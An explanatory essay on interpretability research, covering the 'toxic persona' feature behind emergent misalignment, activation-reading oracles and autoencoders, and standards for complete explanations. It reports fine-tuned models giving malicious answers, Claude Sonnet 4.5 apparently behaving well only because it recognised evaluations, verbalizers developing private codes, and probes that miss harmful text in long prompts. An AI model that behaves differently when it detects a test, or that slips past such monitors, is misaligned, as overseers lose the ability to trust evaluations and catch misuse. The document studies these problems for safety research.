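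However, the features that were best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it from fine-tuned models. As with Gemma's unknown-name feature, a strong effect under steering doesn't show that a feature is the main cause. Features other than the villain feature also change. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, identifies an "assistant persona" feature whose activity falls more than any other's. Steering towards it reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model tested.

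### A power to cause sleep

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*, a candidate for the medical profession explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a dormitive virtue, or power to cause sleep, and the doctors applaud him. Is it any more informative to explain that a model acts like a villain because its villain feature is on?

Taylor, in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, distinguishes several complaints about the candidate's answer. If opium's power to cause sleep is just the fact that it reliably does so, the explanation is circular. If the power is something more, it is mysterious, because we know only its effect. Either way, the answer leaves out the mechanism, in which substances in opium such as morphine bind to receptors in the brain. Taylor also points out that the answer has some content, since it attributes the sleep to something in the opium and not in the sleepers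 or their surroundings.

The feature explanation avoids the first two complaints. Researchers can measure and change the feature's activity, so this activity is a different fact from the model's behaviour. We also know several things about the feature besides its effect.

Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature largely without labels for good or bad behaviour. The autoencoder learned its features from ordinary pretraining text, the huge collection on which a language model first trains. The researchers used the behaviour to choose the final ten features, but when they ranked all 2.1 million using only the fine-tuning datasets, the toxic persona still came 58th. Someone reading through the top 100 would have come across it, but wouldn't have known how much it mattered.

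Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same responses twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of persona directions. Nadaf saved these before testing any misaligned model, so that they were not chosen by their effect on such models. Adding them to the original model raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to as much as 45.4%.

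The feature is also active on text unrelated to fine-tuning, including villains' speech and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), especially jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without morals. This gives "villain" a meaning independent of the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

The feature can also predict misbehaviour. When Wang and colleagues made 5% of the training answers incorrect, the feature's activity rose substantially, although the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. If "toxic persona" were just another name for giving malicious answers, the feature couldn't become active before the model gave any.

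Finally, the feature was active in every misaligned model the researchers examined, even though the models were trained on data as seemingly unrelated as insecure code and bad legal advice. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that training on different narrow datasets also changes the weights in similar ways.

A sleeping power has no comparable evidence behind it. But the third complaint still applies, because most of the mechanism is missing.

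### What turns the feature on

Wang and colleagues did not trace the toxic persona feature back to the prompt, and suggested that doing so might require work on circuits. Tracing it would be harder than tracing the toy French detector, because the feature is often most active on words with no obvious connection to villains. It seems to encode a property of a long passage.

The prompt "I need money, and quick" doesn't mention a villain, so something in the fine-tuned model's changed weights must make the villain feature more active on such prompts. We would need to know what that is, and how later layers get from an active villain feature to a plan to rob a bank. Explaining that step by imagining the persona as a little villain who thinks up the crimes would bring back the homunculus.

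This gap limits what the explanation can predict. Nadaf's misaligned model gave bad answers to some questions nearly half the time and never to others, and we can't predict which questions will get bad answers just from knowing that the model has a villain feature. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* found that misalignment appears more readily when the test prompts share an underlying structure with the training prompts, and when they leave more room for coherent harmful answers. A traced circuit might explain this pattern.

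As a local explanation, "the villain feature is on" is progress because it attributes a malicious answer to a measurable state of the network. It does not explain how the network gets into that state.

### Why training strengthens the persona

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to predict the answers in its dataset. Wang and colleagues suggested that it's easier to do this by strengthening a persona the model already has than by learning a narrow behavior, such as writing insecure code, and leaving everything else unchanged. A villain is more likely to give bad medical advice, so amplifying a villain persona reduces the loss on a dataset of such advice, but it also strengthens the persona's other behaviors.

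The researchers tested part of this by steering the original model towards the toxic persona without training it. The loss fell on every bad-advice dataset and rose on almost every good-advice one. But a narrow solution would also reduce the loss, so this result doesn't explain why training relies on the broad one. They called the mechanism unclear.

A toy model shows one way it could happen. Let g be the strength of the persona, and let n₁ to nₖ be k narrow adjustments that affect only the training task. Suppose the score of a bad answer is

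z = pg + n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ

where p is the persona's effect on these answers, and everything except p starts at zero. The simplest training method, gradient descent, changes each quantity in proportion to its effect on z. So g grows p times as fast as each n, and since z contains g multiplied by p, the persona's contribution grows p² times as fast. Its share of the total is p²/(p² + k).

| Narrow adjustments (k) | Persona's share if p = 4 | Persona's share if p = 12 |
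|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 99% |
| 16 | 50% | 90% |
| 144 | 10% | 50% |

In this model, the villain persona grows because it already has a large effect on the training answers, not because it is villainous. The persona matters less when training can make many narrow adjustments instead.

Research on real models fits this picture fairly well. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Anna Soligo and colleagues found that different fine-tuned models converge on a shared direction for general misalignment. They argued that the general solution is more stable and has a lower loss than the narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 learning schedules on one model and dataset, and none improved behaviour on other topics without a higher training loss.

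In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. With LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change, 3.4% of answers were misaligned. With full fine-tuning, which lets all the weights change, only 0.3% were. They concluded that the persona is a shortcut for reducing the loss, and that a model doesn't need it if it has enough capacity to learn the task in other ways. Yet full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still made about 19% of answers misaligned. In the toy model, this would correspond to a larger p, since a villain's character has more to do with harmful advice than with faulty code.

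They also estimated how relevant the persona was to the loss on four datasets. Ranking the datasets by this estimate gave the same order as ranking them by misalignment rate. With only four datasets, this would happen by chance one time in 24, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

Steering the model away from the persona during training, an obvious remedy if the persona is a shortcut, increased misalignment when Drake and Eberstadt tried it with bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%, and in a smaller model from about 24% to 50%. According to Nadaf, their explanation is that training compensates for the steering. In the toy model with p = 4 and k = 1, suppose z has to reach 4 and steering subtracts 1 from g throughout training. The persona's contribution then has to grow to about 7.5 instead of 3.8, and all of it remains after the steering stops.

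Nadaf removed the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But the model no longer gave the narrow bad advice either. Perhaps reckless advice in one field is already part of the persona, in which case there may be no separate narrow task to learn. Nadaf cautions that both results come from the same alignment scores, so the loss of the narrow behaviour is not independent evidence.

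In another of Nadaf's experiments, the first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards malicious answers slightly more than the first step on the same code with an educational framing. Ordinary chat data pushed it further still. After training, the models given the educational version misbehaved at least as often as the others, at 4.5% to 8.0% compared with 1.8% to 5.2%. The contrast that Betley and colleagues found did not appear in this model's answers, so an explanation based on the apparent intent of the data may not apply to every model.

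### Can the chain end in the training data?

The toy model takes p as given. A villain persona presumably affects medical advice because pretraining text contains many characters who are cruel, dishonest and reckless at once, so the language model learns these traits together. This step moves the explanation from the network to its training data.

To look for such text, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the features that cause misalignment. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and cynical opinion pieces. They used these web documents as a substitute for the training data of their four models, which isn't public.

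They then fine-tuned models on the documents they had found, but this didn't produce coherent misalignment, even when they rewrote the documents as answers to questions. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. They also had another language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on these gave a rate of 10.4% with few incoherent answers, compared with 4.0% when the inspiration was random documents. One interpretation they offer is that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of teaching a new one.

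Whether the training data is a proper place to stop explaining depends on the question. The data can't explain how a prompt activates the villain feature because, as with modular addition, how the network computes something is a separate question from how it was trained.

Training data is the right kind of explanation for why the network has a villain feature at all. It does trace villainy to something already villainous, the speech of villains in novels. But the explanation only had to show how a network came to represent villains, and a novel doesn't contain a network's representation of anything. Why people write about villains is a reasonable question for other fields.

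Even so, "it learned this from its training data" is nearly as empty as the sleeping power on its own. It is true of almost everything a language model does, just as every activation traces back to the input in finitely many steps. An informative version has to identify the relevant data and establish what would happen without it. Researchers have done this for fine-tuning, where replacing bad advice with good advice prevents the misalignment. For pretraining, the evidence is only a correlation between documents and features. The direct test would be to add or remove such documents and train again, which Vetter and colleagues lacked the resources to do.

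The model must also have generalised the villain persona from many documents, since no single document contains it. By contrast, for a memorised fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, the text states the pairing that the network stores. A list of the documents behind the persona would show what material the model could learn from, but not why training combined cruelty, sarcasm and bad advice into directions that fine-tuning can so easily strengthen.

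## Language models that explain activations

Researchers recognised the villain feature by reading the texts that activated it most strongly. Nobody can do this for all 2.1 million features in the same dictionary, so a language model often writes the labels. But the labelling model is itself a neural network that nobody fully understands, so its labels seem to need explaining too.

### How to score a label

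Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced a way to write and test labels automatically in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. For each neuron, their method has three steps:

1. Show GPT-4 some texts, with the neuron's activation beside each token, and ask for a short description of what activates it.
2. Give GPT-4 the description and some texts without the activations, and ask it to predict the activation on each token.
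3. Compare the predictions with the real activations. The score is essentially their correlation, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron responds to the Arabic script, whatever the language. The table compares two labels for it.

| Token | Real activation | Prediction from "Arabic language" | Prediction from "Arabic script" |
|---|---|---|---|
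| Arabic | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Arabic | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Persian | 9 | 0 | 10 |

Both labels score 0.99 on the first four tokens. Adding the Persian token lowers the score of "Arabic language" to 0.66 but leaves "Arabic script" at 0.99. A high score therefore means little unless the test includes texts for which rival labels predict different activations.

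OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. People wrote better labels than GPT-4. Scores improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its label after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether a neuron is active on all the texts that fit its label and on no others, and found high error rates even for the labels with the most confident scores.

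Researchers have since applied the method to the features of sparse autoencoders. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. It also found that the labels resembled labels written by humans.

Even an explanation with a perfect score describes only what activates a neuron. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might help later layers predict a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and the explanation would get the same score in either case.

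### Asking questions about activations

A more recent approach is to train a language model to read activations directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of several models to answer questions about the originals' activations. An oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the original model's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

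new h = h + |h| × v/|v|

The bars stand for length. If h has length 5 and v has length 200, v is scaled down to length 5 before being added, so activations from any layer have a suitable size.

The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions the original model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to produce the words just before or after the activations. The hardest tests used models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, although its training had included no activations from fine-tuned models. But on one of the three kinds of secret tested, simply prompting the model worked better.

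Karvonen and colleagues warned that oracles often guess wrong and answer even when they have little information. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently invented details when pressed for specifics.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, blamed part of this on training questions that couldn't be answered from the activations. They split the reasoning that a model writes before its answer into two halves and had another language model write questions about the second half. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first half but answerable from its activations. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

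The improved oracles still often made things up. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight replies agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items still had an answer.

### From activation to text and back

Oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this by training two models together at Anthropic. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Their measure of success is

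1 − (average error of the reconstructions) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstructions give an error of 3, the reconstructions reduce the error by a fraction of 0.7. For three Claude models, this fraction was between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the team first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. They then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that starting point.

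The finished descriptions are fluent but often wrong about details. For one text about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The rate of such false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by other methods.

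### Who explains the explainer?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the verbalizer as a black box, since nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of its description. One could object that they have explained one opaque system with another. If we trust a description because the verbalizer can read activations, we need to know how it reads them. A second verbalizer could describe the first one's activations, but the same question would arise about the second. The verbalizer looks a lot like a homunculus, since it reads the network's state for us in a way nobody has explained.

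This regress is vicious only if a label gets its credibility from the labeller, which a label that passes a good test doesn't need to do. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's point that the origin of a hypothesis has no bearing on its justification. In the table, "Arabic script" predicts the activations equally well whether it came from GPT-4, a linguist or a lucky guess. A short program that looks up each character could make the predictions, so even the second step needs no language model. The explanation is then not transmissive, because the reason to believe the label is that known characters match measured activations, and we can establish both without understanding GPT-4.

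Some of the Claude descriptions have passed tests like this. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested it took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the team to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph, which doesn't use the descriptions, showed features for "ends with 91" already active on the original question.

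Interventions can also test a description. In one experiment, Claude's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and Claude usually gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. The researchers edited the description of one activation so that even numbers were penalised, then rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions. Adding the difference between these two activations to Claude's own activation made Claude give odd numbers more often than adding a random direction did. Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the activation to the choice, but point out that it doesn't settle whether the activation represents a belief about rewards, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

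So the reply to the objection seems right. We can use a labeller we don't understand, as long as we test its labels independently. But even a well-tested label doesn't show how the network computes the labelled feature, which is the question Smith raised about the Arabic feature. Karvonen and colleagues make the same point about oracles, which give answers without exposing any mechanism.

### Answers that come from the prompt

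A description can pass a test without coming from the activations in any useful sense. If a prompt mentions the United States and the question is about the country's currency, any capable language model can answer "dollar". Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared a model trained to answer questions about activations with the same base model given only the original prompt. Across six sets of such questions, both approaches averaged 64% with Llama. With Ministral, another open model, the prompt alone did better, at 68% compared with 61%.

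Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to recover the prompt from the activations. On most of the question sets, answering from the recovered text worked about as well as answering directly from the activations. An oracle could therefore succeed by recovering the prompt and then answering from its own knowledge, a shortcut known as text inversion.

An experiment with invented people showed this happening. The verbalizer was trained on facts about them, such as their favourite foods, but the model whose activations it read was not. If the verbalizer reported only what was in the activations, it would have had none of these facts to report. It still gave the invented answers between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the kind of fact. Presumably it got the person's name from the activations and the fact from its own training.

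Such methods may still find something else. Karvonen and colleagues ran the reverse test, using facts that only the original model had learned and that nobody could guess from the names. Oracles for open models got about 14% right, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35% right.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age, historical period or native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. The descriptions revealed information that Qwen had failed to report from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so someone auditing Qwen with a stronger model might only need to give that model the text.

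*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests whether descriptions of activations help to explain why a model did something, by asking for predictions of whether a particular edit to a prompt will change the model's behaviour. None of the three activation-reading tools improved on predictions from the transcript alone. Their outputs nearly always mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour had a description stating that one caused the other. The same kinds of tools do help to uncover secrets that researchers have trained into a model, so success at that task is weak evidence that a tool can explain ordinary behaviour.

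### Checkers that share the mistake

GPT-4 both wrote and tested the original neuron labels. If it mistakes Persian for Arabic, it will label the neuron in the table "Arabic language" and later predict 10 instead of 0 for the Persian token. The wrong label will then score 0.99. The prediction is accurate only because GPT-4 makes the same mistake twice, and a reader who can tell the languages apart will be misled. Asking an oracle the same question ten times wouldn't help either, since it can make the same mistake every time.

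The risk is greater for a verbalizer and reconstructor, because they train together. If the verbalizer writes "red" whenever the activation represents blue, the reconstructor can learn to turn "red" back into blue. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found private codes of this kind in all five standard training runs on small artificial tasks where the true content of every activation was known. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the pair's output, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, so the drop wasn't due to the new reconstructor being worse overall.

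Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in Claude's descriptions by paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. But a code that swaps red and blue could survive translation, because a reconstructor that understands French would read "rouge" as blue too.

A false claim in a description can also have little effect on the reconstruction. Dingeto took descriptions from a publicly released verbalizer for Qwen 2.5 7B and replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one. Only about 2% of the 1,517 replacements detectably changed the reconstruction. The true figure is probably higher, because the test misses many claims that do affect the reconstruction, but most of the reconstruction score seems to come from the general subject of the text.

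Šekrst and Geld give a reason to expect this. They imagine an activation described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part of the description may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, the second part can be false without making the reconstruction worse, even though it is the part meant to explain the behaviour.

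Better training helps with some of these problems. Bazzani and Mossing briefly rewarded true claims about the text at the end of training, and the share of accurate claims rose substantially. The descriptions became vague when they did this throughout training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained the verbalizer on how well its text narrows down the range of possible activations, which slowed the growth of false claims in three families of open models. Dingeto trained the model under study to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. A simple independent classifier could then score a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without this training, but only for facts chosen in advance.

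None of this tests claims about what a model privately believes, which are often the claims an auditor cares about most. According to some descriptions of Claude's activations, it suspects a safety test when its written answer doesn't mention one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these descriptions became less common, or at least no more common, when they made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that the same change would occur if the activations only registered that a prompt sounded artificial.

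## How to tell a postponed explanation from a finished one

Seven questions help to decide whether an explanation is finished. They follow from the distinction between vicious and benign regress. Interpretability researchers have no agreed checklist of this kind. An explanation that fails one of the questions may still be true and useful, but it is unfinished.

### Seven questions

One test of an explanation is whether it answers the question that someone asked, including whether that question is local or global. This is easy to get wrong. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that had to choose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the right city's lead by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero barely changed it. But giving the 12 neurons the values they had on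 questions about other capitals made almost no difference. They seem to supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs for every question of this type. This helps explain how the model answers such questions at all, but not why it picks Paris over Stockholm.

An explanation is transmissive, and only moves the question, if it depends on the explaining feature already having the property in question. Modular addition is the best example because the same step first failed this test and later passed it. The first account relied on a layer that had already added the numbers, while the later one explained how neurons that don't compute the sum produce that layer's output. A single transmissive step does no harm if the explanation continues past it, as it does for the curve detectors that get input from earlier curve detectors.

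The inputs should also be simpler than the feature they explain. Claude's "6 plus 9" feature passes this test, because it depends on both numbers and each of its inputs depends on only one. The chain of seven Copenhagen features fails, because each does roughly what the one before it did. Outside arithmetic, which of two features is simpler is often a matter of judgement.

The chain of explanation should end at a grounded component, not an error node. In the sparse model that closes strings, the chain reaches the tokens in two steps. "The model memorised it" is a proper end only for facts that no shorter rule generates.

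In a finished explanation, the unexplained remainder should be too small to change the answer. Researchers need to test this with the remainder left in place. The 14-piece graph for predicting a closing bracket, for example, worked only while the rest of the model was turned off.

One test of a finished explanation is whether someone can use it alone to rebuild the part or predict what it will do. The clearest example is the curve detectors that researchers wrote by hand. Predicting a mistake that the label wouldn't suggest is nearly as good, as when researchers used the symbols @@ to disrupt Claude's line breaks.

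A label passes the final test if it predicts something that researchers can verify without trusting whoever wrote it. For example, plotting a feature over 10,000 sums showed that its label should be "6 plus 9", not "ends in 5". When GPT-4 both writes a label and tests it, the same error can affect both steps.

The table applies these questions to eight explanations.

| To be explained | Already has the property? | Simpler inputs? | Chain ends at | Remainder | Rebuilt or predicted? | Label check | Verdict |
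|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How InceptionV1 detects curves | In one step only | Yes | Pixels | Many small weights | Rebuilt by hand | Drawn curves | Finished |
| How a network adds modulo 59 | No | Yes | Tokens, known weights | 3–5% error | Error bounded | Every sum | Finished |
| How Claude gets the last digit of 36 + 59 | No | Yes | Tokens | Error nodes | Partly | 10,000 sums | Mostly finished |
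| How Claude detects that a word won't fit on a line | No | Yes | Token lengths | Lines of uneven width | Predicted a mistake | Character counts | Finished for fixed widths |
| How Gemma recognises an unknown name | Yes | Unknown | An unexplained feature | Most of the mechanism | Weak effect at normal strength | Known and unknown names | Postponed |
| How Pythia retrieves an athlete's sport | Partly | Partly | A stored table | How the table works | Predictions failed | Real sports facts | Contents finished, mechanism open |
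| What GPT-2's Einstein feature consists of | No | Yes | No clear smallest part | 45% of the variance | Mixed results | A language model | Partly finished |
| How a fine-tuned GPT-4o comes to act like a villain | Largely | Unknown | An unexplained feature | Most of the mechanism | Predicted misbehaviour | Unrelated texts | Postponed |

The last verdict would be milder for a local question, such as why the model gave one particular malicious answer.

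### When to stop

An explanation that stops too early restates the behaviour, as when someone says that a model recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature. Someone who never stops explaining ends up with a list of every multiplication, which is complete but impossible to understand. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi call this list the "straightforward explanation". They don't consider it a good explanation, even though it exists for every network and every input, consists of real causes, and gives the output exactly.

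To say what it lacks, they collect a set of explanatory virtues from the philosophy of science. These are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider three of them the most important for choosing between explanations:

- Simplicity, which they would rather measure by the length of the explanation than by the number of things it mentions.
- Fruitfulness, meaning that it predicts observations that nobody had when they devised it.
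- Being hard to vary, meaning that no small change to the explanation would improve it.

They define the last one with a score:

score = log P(data | explanation) − length of the explanation

An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit lowers its score. Suppose we use a label to predict whether a feature is active on each of a set of texts, and assign each prediction a 90% chance of being right. Correcting one wrong prediction then raises the first term of the score by log₂(0.9/0.1), or about 3.2 bits. Changing "Arabic language" to "Arabic script" hardly affects the label's length, so if the change corrects five predictions about Persian texts, the score rises by about 16 bits, which means the first label was easy to vary. Adding "except in the text about camels" might correct one more prediction, but if the exception takes 10 bits to state, the score falls by about 7 bits.

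The list of multiplications is far too long, and it predicts nothing new because every input needs its own list. "Arabic feature" is short but doesn't predict which mistakes the model will make. The account of Claude's line breaks lies between the two. One rotation replaces 100 arrows and covers many line widths, and it led researchers to correctly predict that they would find more attention heads of the same kind.

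By the same standard, Ayonrinde and Jaburi find sparse autoencoders only moderately hard to vary. Some features hardly affect the model's output, so their values are almost unconstrained, and researchers can always make the dictionary larger. One remedy they discuss, choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest total description instead of the one with the fewest active features, avoids some unwanted feature splitting.

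These virtues don't rule out a vicious regress by themselves. "The villain feature is on" is short, and the feature can give early warning of misbehaviour, but most of the mechanism is missing. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that a mechanistic explanation must also give a continuous causal chain with no unexplained gaps. Few explanations of language models would qualify, since every error node is a gap. The scoring guide in *Evaluating Explanations* gives partial credit for explaining part of a network, which seems right as long as researchers say where the gap is.

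### More than one route to the inputs

More than one explanation can reach the inputs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for them to enumerate the candidates. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

An even smaller network shows how the problem arises. It has two neurons, h₁ = ReLU(A + B) and h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 0.5), and outputs 3h₁ − 4h₂.

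| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

To describe this as logic, we have to choose a threshold above which each neuron counts as "on". With thresholds of 0.5 for h₁ and 1 for h₂, h₁ means "at least one input is 1", h₂ means "both are 1", and the output is "h₁ but not h₂". With thresholds of 1.5 and 0.25, the two neurons swap meanings and the output is "h₂ but not h₁". Both accounts fit every row, and neither assumes that any part can already compute XOR.

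In this case, an intervention can distinguish the two accounts. When A is 1 and B is 0, setting h₁ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to −2. The first account predicts a fall. On the second account, h₁ was already off, so the output should not have changed.

Interventions did not single out one explanation of the trained network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that compute XOR with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. Each had about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates on average, or more than 45,000 in total. They then started instead with two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's steps should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

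As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training one network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Choosing the simplest candidate still left more than one explanation.

Large models may not have the same problem. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task. After "A B C D … A B C", for example, the model should write D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections but may share a mechanism. Connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and a core that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance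 in every model but the smallest. Even repeating the search on the same kind of token gave different circuits. If two connections can do the same job, a small change can affect which one the search keeps.

This kind of multiplicity is fairly harmless, since the circuits differ but the computation appears to be the same. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and their tests detected two mechanisms. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, found that different reasonable choices in the analysis led to circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

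Yavuz found that different sets of neurons can produce the same change in a model's answer. When a model is asked a riddle whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*, copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the film's main character can make it prefer Simba. Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that four neurons were enough in one Qwen model. Across three models, the full group reversed the preference on 28 questions of this type. On 17 of them, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse it alone. It is then true that the 12 neurons cause the answer, but this description suggests that they form one fixed unit, when they contain several partly interchangeable ones.

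Philosophers disagree about whether a unique explanation is the right goal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network has one ideal explanation, given by the structure it has learned. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the search for a single correct decomposition, because biologists explain organisms at many levels and choose the level that suits their purpose. Their argument is a good reason to accept both the features and the curve in the line-break study, since both describe the same computation. It doesn't help with XOR, where Méloux and colleagues found conflicting explanations even when they held the purpose and the type of explanation fixed.

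So reaching the inputs is evidence against a vicious regress, but it doesn't establish that the network works as the explanation describes. *Evaluating Explanations* cites, for example, two teams that studied group multiplication, which includes tasks such as combining two reorderings of a list into one. The teams gave incompatible explanations of the same model, and both looked valid.

### When an unexplained feature is enough

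Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may not need to be unique if it is good enough for prediction or control. Similarly, features that nobody has explained may still be useful for those purposes, just as a thermometer is useful to someone who doesn't know why mercury expands.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues for this approach. The company's interpretability team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and now prefers problems where it can measure success. The leading example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on existing tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising them. When researchers steered the model away from a direction for being under evaluation, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They didn't need to know how the model recognises a test. Nanda (2025)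 adds in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods.

The 8% is meaningful only if steering revealed the misbehaviour and didn't cause it. Checking this calls for careful controls, such as steering in random directions, but it doesn't require tracing the feature back to the tokens.

Monitoring and steering need different evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three conditions, taken from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to change the activations so that the model treats an input as having the property when it doesn't. A monitor can work with only the first condition, but steering also needs the activations to affect behaviour. Neither needs an account of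 what produces the activations, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a less precise explanation may be enough for both.

The reply is weaker when the inputs change. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as a separate language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed a deployment. But existing types of probe did badly on long prompts when trained on short ones.

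Averaging can make a probe miss harmful text in a long prompt. Suppose a probe scores each token and flags a prompt if the average is above zero. Ten harmful tokens score 5 each and all the others score −1. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the average is (50 − 10)/20 = 2, so the probe flags it. If the same ten tokens appear in a prompt of 1,000, the average is (50 − 990)/1,000 = −0.94, and the probe misses them. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long prompts from a design that uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average.

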